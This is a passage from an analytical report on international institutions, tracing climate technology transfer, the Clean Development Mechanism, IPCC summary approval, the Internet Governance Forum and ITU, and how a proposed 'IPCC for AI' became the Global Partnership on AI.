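The dispute at WHO over who should pay for research resembled one in the climate talks. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 requires developed countries to take "all practicable steps" to promote and finance the transfer of climate technology, especially to developing countries. Under the convention, how far developing countries carry out their own commitments will depend on whether they receive the money and technology.

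### Patents and money

Developing countries wanted to turn this general promise into something they could enforce. Before the Copenhagen conference of 2009, the Group of 77 and China proposed a technology body with its own fund that developed countries would pay for. Some governments also proposed looser patent rules, including compulsory licences, which let local firms make a patented product without the owner's consent, and the exclusion of climate technologies from patenting in developing countries. The United States and other technology owners refused, much as they had in the talks on a technology-transfer code. They argued that firms would invest less in inventions they couldn't protect.

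In December 2010, at Cancún, governments agreed on a Technology Mechanism with two parts. The Technology Executive Committee, a group of 20 experts, analyses policy and makes recommendations. The Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN) helps developing countries that ask for assistance. The Cancún decision doesn't mention intellectual property, and it gave the centre no guaranteed income. Governments had formally proposed the tasks that they left out, so the mandate clearly narrowed in negotiation. The technology article of the 2015 Paris Agreement doesn't mention patents either.

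Leaving out patents was less serious than leaving out money, and may have harmed developing countries less than they feared. In *Intellectual Property and Access to Clean Energy Technologies in Developing Countries* (2007), the lawyer John Barton found that the basic technologies for solar power, wind power and biofuels were mostly out of patent, and that competition between suppliers generally kept licence fees down. He was less sure about wind, where a few firms dominated. The price of solar panels then fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s, largely because of mass production in China. That fall probably did more to spread the technology than any UN body could have.

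### What the Climate Technology Centre does

A government applies to the centre through a national office. The centre designs a response and usually hires one of the more than 900 firms, universities and other organisations in its network to carry it out. According to CTCN (2026), 117 developing countries had made 536 requests by August 2026, and the centre had completed 170 of them. The most common requests were for information or decision-making tools (29% of those processed), feasibility studies (17%) and sector roadmaps or strategies (14%). Recent projects include a hydrogen roadmap for Cambodia, a drought-risk module for Ecuador's monitoring system and a trial of waste-derived fuels in Algerian cement plants.

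These figures come from UNFCCC's *Report on the third independent review of the effective implementation* (2026), in which the consultancy Ernst & Young reviewed the centre's work from 2021 to 2025 for the convention's secretariat.

| Year | Cash received, US$ million | Share of year-end funds without earmarks | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12.1 | 16% | 23 |
| 2022 | 14.2 | 32% | 46 |
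| 2023 | 9.4 | 47% | 25 |
| 2024 | 4.7 | 44% | 24 |
| 2025 | 9.8 | 51% | 29 |

The centre received about $50 million over the five years, which is very little for a body meant to serve the whole developing world. The year-end balances used for the third column are somewhat doubtful, because the 2024 balance is larger than the 2023 balance and 2024 receipts combined. If the shares are roughly right, the centre gained more freedom over its money but did not move towards contested work. It stays away from patents because of its mandate, not its donors.

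The reviewers found that countries generally valued the help. National offices rated it 3.2 out of 4 on average, but only 33 people answered that question. Some projects took so long to start that they were no longer relevant. Cooperation with the big climate funds had led to few larger projects, although one programme of 25 small pilots helped secure $17 million to expand climate adaptation work.

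The centre often far exceeds its own targets. In 2025 it counted 68 policies, plans, laws and similar documents that it had helped countries produce, against a target of ten. But it rarely checks what happened after its projects ended. The previous review, in 2021, recommended regular checks of this kind and more fundraising, and Ernst & Young recommended both again.

### What passed at Antalya

At their 2025 conference in Belém, governments extended the centre's term to 2041 and began looking for an organisation to host it. They also adopted the Belém Technology Implementation Programme, which will run until at least 2034, according to the UNFCCC.

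The dispute over money resurfaced in the choice of host. UNFCCC's *Host of the Climate Technology Centre* (2026), a draft decision from June 2026, named the UN Environment Programme, which already ran the centre, as host for five years with two possible renewals. It also contained two alternative paragraphs on funding. One would invite governments "in a position to do so" to contribute, along with development funds, companies and philanthropists. The other would invite developed countries in particular to provide "adequate, predictable and sustained" money. Even the second was only an invitation, so developing countries were asking for much less than they had before Copenhagen.

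The annual climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that governments adopted seven decisions on technology, including one that settled the question of the host. Governments failed to agree on the main political text, the "Antalya pact", and postponed decisions on a programme for cutting emissions and on guidance for national climate plans.

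Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung, who write for Third World Network, mainly blame the EU for insisting on language about fossil fuels that more than 100 developing countries didn't support. Either way, countries reached consensus on the technology decisions, which needed it just as the pact did.

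Besides the technology decisions, governments at Antalya adopted decisions on climate finance, adaptation and help for workers affected by the move to clean energy, although both accounts describe the results as weak or limited. The fight over fossil fuels continued until the last hours, so technical assistance continued alongside the dispute but did not replace it.

### A pilot that led to a rule

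The convention also allowed developed countries to meet their commitments "jointly" with others. Norway and the United States, among others, wanted a country to earn credit for funding emission cuts abroad, where they might be cheaper. Cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate in Poland as in Norway.

Many developing countries objected because they thought rich countries would use the credits to avoid cutting their own emissions. They also feared that foreign investors would buy up the cheapest cuts, leaving only expensive ones if developing countries later accepted targets themselves.

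Governments meeting in Berlin in 1995 compromised on a pilot phase for "activities implemented jointly". Countries could run joint projects, and developing countries could volunteer to host them, but nobody would receive credit. The projects had to bring "real, measurable and long-term" benefits that would not have occurred otherwise, and their funding had to be additional to existing aid. Governments promised a "conclusive decision" by the end of the decade on the pilot and what would follow it. WHO's members set no comparable deadline for deciding on a research treaty when they chose demonstration projects in 2013.

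More than 150 projects eventually joined the pilot, many of them in eastern Europe. Sweden, for instance, paid to convert heating plants in the Baltic states from fossil fuels to wood. Such projects showed how hard it is to establish a baseline, meaning the emissions that would have occurred without the project.

Suppose a project cuts a heating plant's emissions from 10,000 tonnes a year to 4,000. If the plant would otherwise have run unchanged for ten years, the project saves 60,000 tonnes. If the owner would have replaced the boiler after three years anyway, with the same effect on emissions, it saves only 18,000. Credits for the other 42,000 tonnes would let the investing country emit more without any matching cut elsewhere. Nobody can observe what the owner would have done, and both the investor and the host gain from exaggerating the savings.

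In December 1997, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets for developed countries and let them earn credits from projects abroad. Article 6 covers projects in other countries with targets, an arrangement usually called joint implementation. Article 12 created the Clean Development Mechanism for projects in developing countries. These projects must produce "real, measurable, and long-term benefits" and emission reductions additional to any that would otherwise occur. Both requirements closely follow the Berlin wording.

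But the pilot can't have settled the argument over credits, because most of its projects had barely started when governments reached agreement at Kyoto. The targets probably mattered more. Binding limits made cheap emission cuts abroad valuable to rich countries, and the United States in particular made this flexibility a condition of accepting targets. Developing countries could also hope for investment. The pilot helped in more practical ways, by giving negotiators tested wording, national officials experience of approving projects, and the people who wrote the detailed rules adopted at Marrakesh in 2001 years of earlier work on baselines.

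The resulting mechanism was far larger than the pilot. It registered more than 7,800 projects and issued over two billion credits, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent. It also appears to have moved more technology than the bodies created for that purpose. *Analysis of technology transfer in CDM projects* (Seres, Haites and Murphy, 2009) examined 3,296 registered and proposed projects and found that about 36%, or almost 1,200, claimed to involve technology transfer. The developers made these claims themselves, and some of the proposed projects may never have gone ahead. Still, the Climate Technology Centre has completed far fewer projects, 170 in total, and many of those were studies.

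But the pilot had not solved the baseline problem. In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, Cames and colleagues (2016) at the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, concluded that 85% of the projects they analysed were unlikely to have produced emissions cuts that were both additional and not overestimated. Governments had built a binding system on a method whose main weakness the pilot had already exposed. A longer trial might have helped, but it might also have changed little, because the mechanism's users gained from generous baselines.

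### A partnership without targets

In July 2005, five months after the Kyoto Protocol took effect, Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States announced the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate. Canada joined in 2007. The six founders produced about half the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Japan was the only founder with a binding target under Kyoto, because the United States and Australia had refused to ratify it and China, India and South Korea had ratified it but had no targets.

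The partnership set no emission targets and placed no binding obligations on its members. Officials and companies worked together in eight task forces, covering aluminium, buildings and appliances, cement, cleaner fossil energy, coal mining, power generation, renewable energy and steel. They approved well over a hundred projects. The steel group compiled a handbook of clean technologies and sent experts to steelworks in China and India to find ways to save energy. Engineers from the power group visited one another's coal plants to compare how they ran them.

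Its budget was small for its membership. Australia promised A$100 million over five years, and President George W. Bush asked the US Congress for $52 million for 2007 but got much less. Its supporters argued that companies would do most of the investing once they saw which equipment paid for itself.

The founders of the Asia-Pacific Partnership declared that it would "complement, but not replace, the Kyoto Protocol". Their best argument was that Kyoto required no cuts from China or India, whose emissions were growing fast, whereas the partnership at least got their factories working on efficiency. US senator John McCain, who favoured limits on emissions, called the partnership a "nice little public relations ploy". Jeffrey McGee and Ros Taplin argued in *The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate: A Complement or Competitor to the Kyoto Protocol?* (2006) that a voluntary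 forum backed by such large emitters could become a rival model and weaken support for binding targets.

Members' later actions provide mixed evidence. In December 2005, Kyoto's parties, including Japan, China and India, began talks on targets for the period after 2012. Australia ratified Kyoto in December 2007, after a change of government. If the partnership was meant to draw countries away from the protocol, it failed in these cases. But Canada, as critics had feared, joined the partnership after its government had said it would not meet its Kyoto target. Because the government had given up on the target first, membership may have given it political cover without changing its policy.

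The partners ended their joint work in April 2011. By then, the Obama administration had started the larger Clean Energy Ministerial, and an initiative linked to it took over the work on steel, cement and power. The United States and Australia had rejected the rules in one forum and then helped create the partnership, which had no such rules. The partnership never retreated from a harder mandate, because no member had proposed one. Its handbook and plant visits were probably useful, but they would have been just as useful to countries that had accepted targets.

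### How governments approve IPCC summaries

Governments have been involved in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) since the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, although it is sometimes treated as the model of a body that keeps science apart from politics. According to Shardul Agrawala's *Context and Early Origins of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1998), the United States helped to make it intergovernmental, partly because some American agencies distrusted assessments by independent scientists.

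The IPCC's early mandate went beyond science. In December 1988, the UN General Assembly asked for recommendations through the IPCC on possible responses to climate change and on what a future climate convention might contain. Two years later, the Assembly gave the treaty negotiations to a separate committee. The IPCC lost a contentious task, but to a body with more power to complete it, so this was more a division of labour than a retreat. The IPCC now describes its reports as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. It can tell governments how much warming to expect from a given level of emissions, and which policies might reduce emissions at what cost, but it does not tell them which level to choose.

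Scientists draft each IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on successive drafts. Member governments then "accept" the long underlying chapters without negotiating the sentences, but their delegates approve the short summary for policymakers line by line. They do this in a meeting with the authors that lasts several days and often runs through the night. If delegates can't agree on a sentence, a smaller group leaves the room to find new wording. The authors check that every change is consistent with the chapters, so delegates can weaken or remove a finding but can't insert one that the science doesn't support.

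The IPCC approves reports by consensus, but its rules don't formally give each government a veto. If members can't agree, the rules require differing views to be explained and, on request, recorded. In practice, delegates usually keep looking for wording that everyone will accept, or they delete the passage.

In Madrid in 1995, for example, the authors wanted to call the human influence on the climate "appreciable". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted any strong statement. After long argument, delegates agreed that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". "Discernible" was weaker, but the oil exporters had now accepted that people were affecting the climate.

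### What approval costs and what it gains

The most detailed study of these revisions is *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016) by Katharine Mach and colleagues. They compared drafts with final texts and found that summaries usually grew during government review and approval, by 17% to 53% in recent assessments. In the one summary they followed through every stage, its authors made most of the changes before the final session, in response to governments' written comments. Changes during the session tended to add examples, policy relevance and finer distinctions. Summaries shrank mainly where the subject was politically sensitive and delegates couldn't agree.

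Three of the four researchers had helped run one of the IPCC's working groups, so they had some reason to view the process favorably. Length is also an imperfect measure, because a summary can grow by a third and still lose its most important paragraph.

Governments made some of the worst cuts in Berlin in April 2014, when they approved a summary on ways to reduce emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that negotiators removed almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject. Any passage that made even one government uncomfortable was removed. Stavins thought the document should be called a summary *by* policymakers rather than *for* them. He noted that many of the delegates also represented their countries in the treaty talks, so they were editing a text that others might soon quote against them.

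At the same session, governments deleted figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Some of the fast-growing middle-income countries feared the grouping would be used to demand cuts from them in the talks before Paris. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who were authors of the report, argued in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014) that this was not simply politics interfering with science, because there are many defensible ways to group countries and each suggests a different view of who is responsible. On this view, the delegates noticed a political choice that the report's authors had made without fully recognising it.

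The loss was limited because the deleted material remained in the underlying report, though few ministers read a hundred-page chapter. Caution can also come from the scientists themselves. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, found that climate scientists had tended to underestimate some changes, and suggested that professional norms of restraint were the reason. Replacing the delegates with more scientists would therefore not necessarily produce bolder summaries.

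IPCC authors' role in approving the text matters a good deal because they can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. Experts lacked that power when governments chose indicators of progress in adapting to climate change at the 2025 Belém conference. The experts had prepared a list of 100 indicators. Near the end of the conference, its Brazilian presidency produced a shorter list of 59, which governments adopted over objections. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025), Switzerland complained that the presidency had modified the indicators instead of selecting from the experts' list, and Sierra Leone called many of them unusable.

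Government approval removes some content from a report, but it also makes it awkward for governments to dispute the findings later. In July 1996, the United States cited the report approved at Madrid when it first called for binding emission targets, a year and a half before Kyoto. The Clinton administration may have been moving that way already, but a text that every government had approved was easier to defend against opponents who questioned the science.

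But governments don't always support the reports they approve. In October 2018, they approved a report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, which they had requested at Paris. At the Katowice climate conference two months later, Kuwait, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. Delegates eventually welcomed its "timely completion" instead. None of the four countries had blocked the findings in the approval session, but they would not endorse them in a forum where the findings could support demands for deeper emissions cuts.

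## Why can the UN's internet governance forum discuss but not decide?

The UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an open annual meeting on internet policy, avoids clashes like the one at Katowice because it makes no decisions. Governments agreed to create it in 2005 after a long dispute about who should oversee the internet's names and addresses, but the agreement did not settle that dispute.

### Who controlled the root

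Computers find one another on the internet by number, and the domain name system translates names such as example.org into those numbers. The root zone file, at the top of the system, lists every top-level domain (such as .org, or .ke for Kenya) and the servers that hold its records. To find a .ke website, a computer queries a root server for the location of the .ke records, then queries the .ke servers for the site. If someone deleted the .ke entry, .ke sites would gradually become unreachable under their usual names, even though their machines were still running.

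From 1998, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, coordinated this system under agreements with the US Department of Commerce. ICANN checked each request to change the root zone file, the department approved it, and the American company VeriSign made the change. Other governments could only advise ICANN, through its Governmental Advisory Committee.

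The US government is not known to have ever deleted a country's domain, but many governments objected that one state had a power over a global network that the others lacked. In August 2005 the US Commerce Department gave them another argument by asking ICANN to delay a new .xxx domain for pornography after American conservative groups complained.

### The options before the summit

The dispute came to a head at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. At Geneva, governments could only record that they had "differing views" on the existing institutions. They asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG), which met four times before reporting in July 2005. According to Intellectual Property Watch, the United States stayed out of the group to avoid having to agree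 to its final report.

WGIG concluded that no single government should have "a pre-eminent role" in international internet governance. Its members couldn't agree on who should have that role instead, so they offered four models. In one, a council of governments would take over the Commerce Department's functions, with ICANN under it. Another would create no new oversight body but might strengthen the existing advisory committee. The other two would also give governments more oversight, and one of them would divide the work among three new bodies. None would put governments in charge of day-to-day technical operations.

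The group separately proposed a forum where governments, companies and civil society could discuss problems such as spam and cybercrime, because no global venue for this existed. Intellectual Property Watch reported that UN officials thought the forum might later become a basis for negotiations. But even this first proposal made the forum a place for discussion, and the plan for it did not narrow between the working group and the summit as the plan for oversight did.

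The United States had stated its position two weeks before the report came out. According to Geist (2005), in *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report*, the US had no intention of giving up control of the root zone file. In September the European Union, which had until then been closer to the US position, proposed that governments set the principles for managing names and addresses. Brazil, China and Iran wanted to go further. The US had few allies left, and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, wrote to the British government, which held the EU presidency, asking it to reconsider.

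Although outnumbered, the United States was a pivotal state because ICANN and VeriSign were both under its jurisdiction and no resolution passed in Tunis could transfer their work to anyone else.

Negotiators reached a deal on the eve of the summit. CircleID's *Notes from Tunis* reported at the time that the United States and ICANN had kept control for the time being and that discussion would continue under the UN. The blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* said more bluntly that the text let everyone "declare victory even though nothing's changed".

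### A forum and a vague promise

WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) asks the forum to discuss public policy issues, spread best practices and help developing countries build expertise. But it gives the forum "no oversight function", makes it a "non-binding process" and gives it no part in running the internet.

Governments that had wanted more got "enhanced cooperation", a separate process to let all governments carry out their responsibilities for international internet policy "on an equal footing". The Secretary-General was to start it by the end of March 2006, and it was supposed to produce principles for managing the internet's critical resources. But the text didn't say which body would host the process or what outcome would complete it. It also excluded technical matters "that do not impact on international public policy issues" and didn't say who would decide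 which matters those were.

UN consultations in 2006 led to no new body. In 2011 India proposed a UN committee of 50 governments to make internet policy, but the proposal did not win enough support. Governments that favoured a similar body said the promise of "enhanced cooperation" made at Tunis remained unfulfilled. The United States and its allies replied that this cooperation was already happening inside ICANN and other existing organisations.

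The General Assembly twice asked for a working group on enhanced cooperation, under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development. The first met in 2013 and 2014. It collected views and mapped the issues, but its members couldn't agree on recommendations. The second began in 2016 and ended in January 2018 with the same result. Both groups needed consensus, which favoured members content with the existing arrangements. After the UN reviewed the subject again in 2025, Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) still described enhanced cooperation as "undefined and unimplemented".

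### What the forum produces

The IGF's 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, had more than 9,000 participants and over 260 sessions, according to the IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026). The topics included AI, cybersecurity, human rights and the risk that the internet will fragment. The organisers compiled the main points of the session reports into the "Lillestrøm IGF Messages". Governments do not negotiate these messages, so a government that dislikes one can ignore it.

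Work continues between the annual meetings. "Best practice forums" gather experience on a subject, such as spam or cybersecurity, and publish it as guidance. "Dynamic coalitions" are voluntary groups of people interested in one issue, such as access for people with disabilities. One coalition wrote a non-binding charter of human rights for the internet. More than 170 national, regional and youth forums have also formed alongside the global one.

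Much of this is useful and nearly all of it is uncontroversial. The Tunis Agenda allows the forum to "make recommendations" where appropriate, but the IGF has never adopted any in its own name, partly because it has no members and so nobody has a clear right to adopt them. This narrows its mandate in practice, though only slightly, since governments could have ignored the recommendations too.

### The vote in Dubai

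Governments that wanted binding rules could turn instead to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that grew out of the telegraph union of 1865. The ITU oversees a treaty on how countries connect their telecommunications networks. In December 2012 it held a conference in Dubai to revise the treaty for the first time since 1988. Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the equipment maker Cisco, recount that the subjects included roaming charges, fraud and, most controversially, the internet.

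Russia and several Arab states wanted the treaty to cover parts of internet governance, including names and addresses. The United States wanted the internet left out. ITU's leaders had said the conference would work by consensus. But late on 12 December, the chair asked delegates to raise their nameplates to show "the feel of the room" on a resolution about the internet, and then treated it as adopted. The resolution was not binding, but it alarmed governments that had come expecting not to be outvoted.

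The next evening Iran called for a vote on a sentence in the treaty's preamble about countries' access to telecommunications services. The sentence passed 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT Split After Split Vote On Internet Governance Resolution* (2012), the vote ended both the debate and the chance of broad agreement.

Of the 151 countries that sent delegations, 144 were entitled to sign, and 89 did so on the last day. The 55 that did not included the United States, Japan and the EU countries, as well as Kenya, Colombia and Costa Rica. ITU's *The treaty signing process explained* notes that many wanted to consult their capitals first, so not all of them had rejected the text. In 1988, 112 countries had signed on the spot.

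The treaty was milder than the dispute over it suggested. By its own terms, it did not cover the content of communications, and its provisions on network security and bulk messages were short and general. DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012) reported critics' fears that governments would still use those provisions to justify censorship. Khalil (2012) reported that the chair, Mohamed al-Ghanim, hoped the 55 would "think again".

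The majority won a vote on the internet, but rules that hardly anyone opposed lost their near-universal reach. Countries outside the new treaty remained under the old one, which also governs their dealings with countries that joined. Britain did not sign and the United Arab Emirates did, so the new provisions on clear roaming prices don't apply between them. According to ITU, other provisions lost in such cases include those on cooperating against spam, reducing electronic waste and providing access for people with disabilities.

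The signatories had about 3.8 billion people by ITU's count, or roughly 54% of the world's population, though ITU put the share at "over 60%". But most of the largest internet companies were based in countries that stayed out, and a treaty on the internet could achieve little without those countries.

### The telecommunication union after Dubai

ITU members did not try to force a decision again. At their 2014 conference in Busan, they declined to adopt an Indian proposal that would have involved ITU in how networks allocate addresses and route traffic. ITU set up two expert groups to review the Dubai treaty, one from 2017 to 2018 and the other from 2019 to 2022. Neither group agreed that the treaty needed another revision.

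ITU's development work meanwhile became more prominent. In 2019 ITU and UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, started a project to connect every school to the internet. ITU also coordinates the annual WSIS Forum, which is separate from the IGF and focuses on using technology for development. The 2026 forum had over 50 UN partners, according to APC's *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026). After the 2025 review, the General Assembly invited ITU to set up a task force on financing. The task force will report in 2027, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*.

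ITU's best-known work on AI follows the same approach. In 2017 it launched the AI for Good summit in Geneva with the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions. The annual summit promotes uses of AI that serve the UN's development goals, such as diagnosing disease or predicting floods. It has expanded to include competitions for start-ups and students, online courses and robot demonstrations. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, in the same month as the summit. AI for Good is also linked to harder work, such as that of a joint ITU and World Health Organization group, which spent five years developing ways to test medical AI systems.

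Defeat in Dubai is at most part of the reason ITU does development work. ITU has had a development branch since 1992, and AI for Good began more than four years after the conference. Members had also never given ITU the job of regulating AI, so its AI projects did not replace an existing mandate.

ITU also still makes binding rules. Every few years, most recently in 2023, its members revise the Radio Regulations, a treaty that divides up radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Two countries that use the same frequency near a shared border can interfere with each other's signals, so even rivals gain from a common rule. ITU's rule-setting stalled over who should control the internet, where countries had no such shared interest.

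### How the United States gave up its role

The original dispute over the root ended outside both the IGF and ITU. In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden began to reveal American surveillance, the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role in the naming system. It asked ICANN to work out a plan with the internet's users and technical bodies, and ruled out any plan that would hand that role to governments or an intergovernmental organisation.

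The planning took two years. Some Republicans in Congress objected that authoritarian governments would gain influence. Four American states sued to stop the change, but a federal judge refused to block it. The department's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016. An affiliate of ICANN now maintains the records, and ICANN's organised community of companies, technical experts, users and governments can remove its directors. Governments still mainly advise. ICANN's board can reject advice on which they all agree, but only with a 60% vote.

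WGIG's principle that no single government should be pre-eminent had therefore largely prevailed after eleven years, though ICANN is still a Californian company under American law. The governments that had asked for an intergovernmental council did not get one. The IGF had kept the subject under discussion by holding public sessions on it from 2007, but the timing suggests that Snowden's disclosures influenced the American decision more than these sessions did.

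### The case for a forum without power

Supporters of the IGF think people attend because it cannot make decisions. Park Indymedia's *IGF Delegation Readings* (2021), a reading pack for delegates, includes the argument that participants can raise an issue "without concern that a decision may be taken against their interests". A company can admit to a security problem, or a government can discuss censorship with its critics, without having to defend a negotiating position. If the IGF made binding decisions, governments would probably also exclude companies and campaigners or limit them to a minor role, because governments rarely let others vote on their legal obligations.

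Defenders of the IGF also argue that the internet did not need the forum to make operational decisions, and that governments gave it the one task nobody else was doing. ICANN decides on new domains, five regional registries hand out addresses, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body of engineers, writes most of the technical standards. The Tunis Agenda credited the existing arrangements with making the internet "highly robust".

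The contrast with Dubai isn't quite a fair argument for this defence. A vote there split ITU's members, while the IGF has held together for twenty years, but the IGF makes no decisions that could split its participants. Its high attendance also doesn't show that it has influenced anyone. A better measure would be how many laws, standards or company policies changed because of its discussions, but there is little systematic evidence on that.

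The defence is also weaker on public policy than on technical matters, because engineers can decide how to route a message but not how far a state may monitor it. During the 2025 review, members of the Group of 77 complained that governments and companies in richer countries increasingly made decisions that affected everyone else. Global Partners Digital (2025) describes this as concern about a "governance deficit". A forum that includes everyone is less valuable to countries that have no say in decisions made elsewhere.

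Governments have also shown that they can make binding internet rules through the UN when enough of them want to. In December 2019, the General Assembly voted by 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin negotiating a treaty on cybercrime, one of the two problems WGIG had suggested for the forum. It adopted the treaty without a vote five years later. Human rights groups and technology companies had opposed the text because they feared governments would use it for surveillance, so the decision somewhat weakened the cooperation that the IGF is supposed to protect.

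### What changed in December 2025

The IGF began with a five-year trial, and the General Assembly renewed its mandate in 2010 and 2015. At the twenty-year review of the World Summit, governments made it permanent. In the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), the UN General Assembly also promised the forum a continued secretariat "on a stable and sustainable basis". The forum no longer needs renewal every ten years, so a hostile government has one fewer opportunity to close it or bargain over its future.

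Making the forum permanent did not give it any power to decide. The United States told the Assembly that it had serious reservations about any standard that "legitimizes international governance of the Internet", but it did not ask for a vote. India welcomed the permanent forum but insisted on the primary role of states in global decisions. Governments with such different views could all accept the forum, most likely because it still binds none of them.

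Developing countries did gain a dialogue among governments in which everyone else could take part. Negotiators settled on this late in the talks, after discussing a separate segment of the forum for governments, which supporters of the open format disliked. At a UN expert meeting in April 2026, participants suggested adapting existing ministerial sessions for the dialogue rather than creating a new track, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Implementing the IGF permanent mandate* (2026). They also wanted outputs that policymakers could act on more easily, and proposed "policy labs" on emerging issues, starting with a one-year pilot. The forum was to keep its "non-negotiating nature".

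The IGF's finances changed less than its status. It has relied on voluntary contributions to a trust fund, while host countries pay much of the cost of the annual meetings. The United Nations' *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026) shows that the fund received $2.42 million in 2025 and spent $1.90 million. UN officials told the Assembly that the department that runs the secretariat would need another $1.27 million for the new mandate, partly to fund six posts, and that carrying out the mandate would depend on the UN having enough cash.

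Two weeks later, members agreed on a UN budget for 2026 that largely followed a proposal to cut spending by 15% and posts by almost 19%, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. Even if the forum received the full $1.27 million and the trust fund kept spending at its 2025 rate, regular UN money would cover only about 40% of the combined total. The experts who met in April expected voluntary contributions to keep paying for most staff and activities.

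Germany brought one million euros to the review, according to Heise's *Internet Governance*. CADE's *ICANN commits US$1 million to support long-term future of Internet Governance Forum* reports that ICANN later approved a one-time gift of $1 million. The gift equals about two-fifths of the trust fund's contributions for 2025. Governments were arguing about oversight of ICANN when they created the forum.

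## How did a proposed "IPCC for AI" become a partnership for applied projects?

Governments gave the Internet Governance Forum no power to make decisions. Canada and France began with a more ambitious plan for artificial intelligence. In June 2018, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron called for an international study group that would become "the global reference" on AI issues, according to Mila's *Signing of the Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) says Canada wanted a counterpart to the IPCC, the climate panel. In June 2020, the two countries and 13 other founding members instead launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which worked mainly on applied projects.

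At the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, France was still saying that the new body would propose guidelines for AI, so the plan changed mostly in the ten months before the launch. Brookings, an American think tank, dates Canada's G7 presidency to 2017 and France's to 2018, each a year too early. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) puts Canada's in 2018.

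### From assessments to projects

In December 2018, the Prime Minister of Canada announced a mandate for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel would analyse AI "in order to guide AI policy development" and produce "reports and assessments" when its members asked for them. It would cover the science, economic effects, human rights and even geopolitics. The mandate gave the panel no power to make rules and didn't mention applied projects.

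In May 2019, Canada and France published a draft declaration and described the panel as a future "global reference point" that would help governments coordinate their AI policies. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, Britain, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest, but the United States was not on the list.

The United States did sign the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which gave GPAI the different role of supporting research and "applied activities" to "bridge the gap between theory and practice", while the OECD provided "international AI policy leadership". In a presentation that November, GPAI (2020) described itself as "Project-oriented".

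GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which ministers revised in Tokyo, explicitly focused the partnership on applying AI and implementing the OECD's principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". They also excluded national defence from its work.

But the same document gave GPAI the job of an assessment panel, which was to make a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent" assessment of what researchers knew about AI, from the technology itself to its social and economic effects. The sentence setting this task copies the IPCC's governing principles almost word for word, including the reference to "adaptation and mitigation", which suits climate change better than AI. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) has the same sentence, so the task predates the Tokyo revision.

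| Text | Scientific assessment | Policy and norms | Applied projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate for the panel, December 2018 | Reports and assessments on request | Analysis to guide policy | None mentioned |
| Founding statement, June 2020 | Research, but no assessment task | Left to the OECD | Added as the main work |
| Revised terms, November 2022 | Included, in the IPCC's words | Norms and high-level policy excluded | Main work |
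| Merger note, June 2024 | IPCC wording dropped | Restored: analysis, guidance and frameworks | Kept, partly outside the common budget |
| Description of the centres, 2026 | None mentioned | Projects inform policy discussions | The centres' main work |

The plan narrowed partly at the founding, when members agreed on something other than the panel to guide policy that two governments had formally proposed. GPAI formally kept the task of assessment for years, but in practice its experts spent their time on projects and summed them up in an annual report. Ministers only had to "welcome and discuss" that report, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries, so ministers could ignore GPAI's findings without contradicting themselves.

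### American reluctance

Brookings recounts that American relations with Canada and France were strained in 2018. Canada and France saw the panel as a check on the free-market American approach to AI, and the United States was the only G7 member that didn't support it at Biarritz. When the Trump administration joined in 2020, it wanted to shape the new body and build a coalition to isolate China. It also insisted on a new name, because "International Panel" recalled the IPCC and climate change.

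Applied projects were missing from the plans of 2018 and 2019 and appeared in the first text that the United States signed. This timing is better evidence about the mandate than the new name is, because the partnership's own documents still used the IPCC's language. The United States also had something close to a veto at that stage, because the partnership would have been worth much less to the others without the country that was home to most of the leading AI companies.

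### Norms for governments, tools for experts

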